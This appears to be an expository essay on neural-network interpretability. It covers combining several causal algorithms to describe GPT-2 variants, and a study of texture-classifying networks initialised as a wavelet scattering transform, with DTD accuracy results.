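If an algorithm describes a network on only some inputs, another may describe it on the rest. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), by Theodora-Mara Pîslar, Sara Magliacane and Atticus Geiger, therefore allows an account of a network to use different algorithms for different inputs. For example, a network that adds three numbers might start by adding the first two on some inputs and the last two on others. In tests on versions of GPT-2 trained on two toy tasks, the combined accounts matched the networks better than any single algorithm did, but accounts that covered more inputs had lower interchange intervention accuracy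 (IIA).

An account of a network can reasonably combine several algorithms. A person might work out 48 + 48 by doubling and 37 + 48 by carrying, and we would say that she knows two methods. But with enough algorithms we could fit any network, and with one algorithm per input the account would be a lookup table. The length of a combined account should therefore include the rule for choosing between the algorithms, and that rule should also work on inputs that the researchers did not use to write it.

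### Networks that start out as algorithms

Researchers can also give a network an algorithm before training and check whether the trained network still uses it. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* for a network that classifies images of textures. They distinguish a generic interpretation, which fits an architecture whatever its weights are, from a specific one, which depends on the particular weights. Engineers can design a network's layers to mirror the steps of an algorithm, but ordinary training may then produce weights with no clear relation to that algorithm, a discrepancy the paper calls the "algorithmic alignment gap".

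Their algorithm, the scattering transform, uses wavelets, which are small striped filters that fade towards the edges. Each wavelet responds to detail of a particular size and direction. The transform applies the wavelets to an image, takes the strength of their responses, applies wavelets again to the result, and averages over the image. Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights so that it did exactly this, then trained it on labelled images. In some runs they added a penalty for moving far from the starting weights.

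To test whether the trained filters were still wavelets, they first checked whether each filter's values added up to zero. A wavelet must meet this condition, so it does not respond to a patch of uniform brightness. For example, the values −1, 2, −1 pass and 1, 2, 1 fail. Filters in networks with the same architecture but random starting weights clearly failed, while a typical filter in the networks that started from the algorithm came much closer to passing. These filters also stayed closer to the original family of wavelets than the randomly started ones did, even when both had moved equally far during training. With a strong penalty, the sizes and directions of the filters that started from the algorithm hardly changed.

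On DTD, a collection of texture photographs, the networks classified the following shares of the test images correctly:

| Network | Trained on 10% of the data | Trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, no penalty | 11.1% | 34.1% |
| Fixed algorithm with a trained final classifier | 17.2% | 35.4% |
| Started from the algorithm, strong penalty | 19.1% | 40.8% |
| Started from the algorithm, no penalty | 19.3% | 43.3% |

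With all the data, staying close to the algorithm lowered performance by about 2.5 percentage points. But even with the strong penalty, the trained network did 5.4 points better than the fixed algorithm. That improvement must come from what training changed, which the original algorithm does not describe. Training also allowed the network to combine information from separate channels of the image, which the original network processed independently.

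The filter tests therefore show that individual parts of the network kept roughly their original meaning, but not that the whole network still carries out the scattering transform. Replacing every trained filter with the nearest wavelet and measuring how much of the improvement remains would test this more directly. For the randomly initialized networks, the tests rule out interpreting the filters as wavelets, but these networks might still run some other algorithm that nobody has thought to look for.
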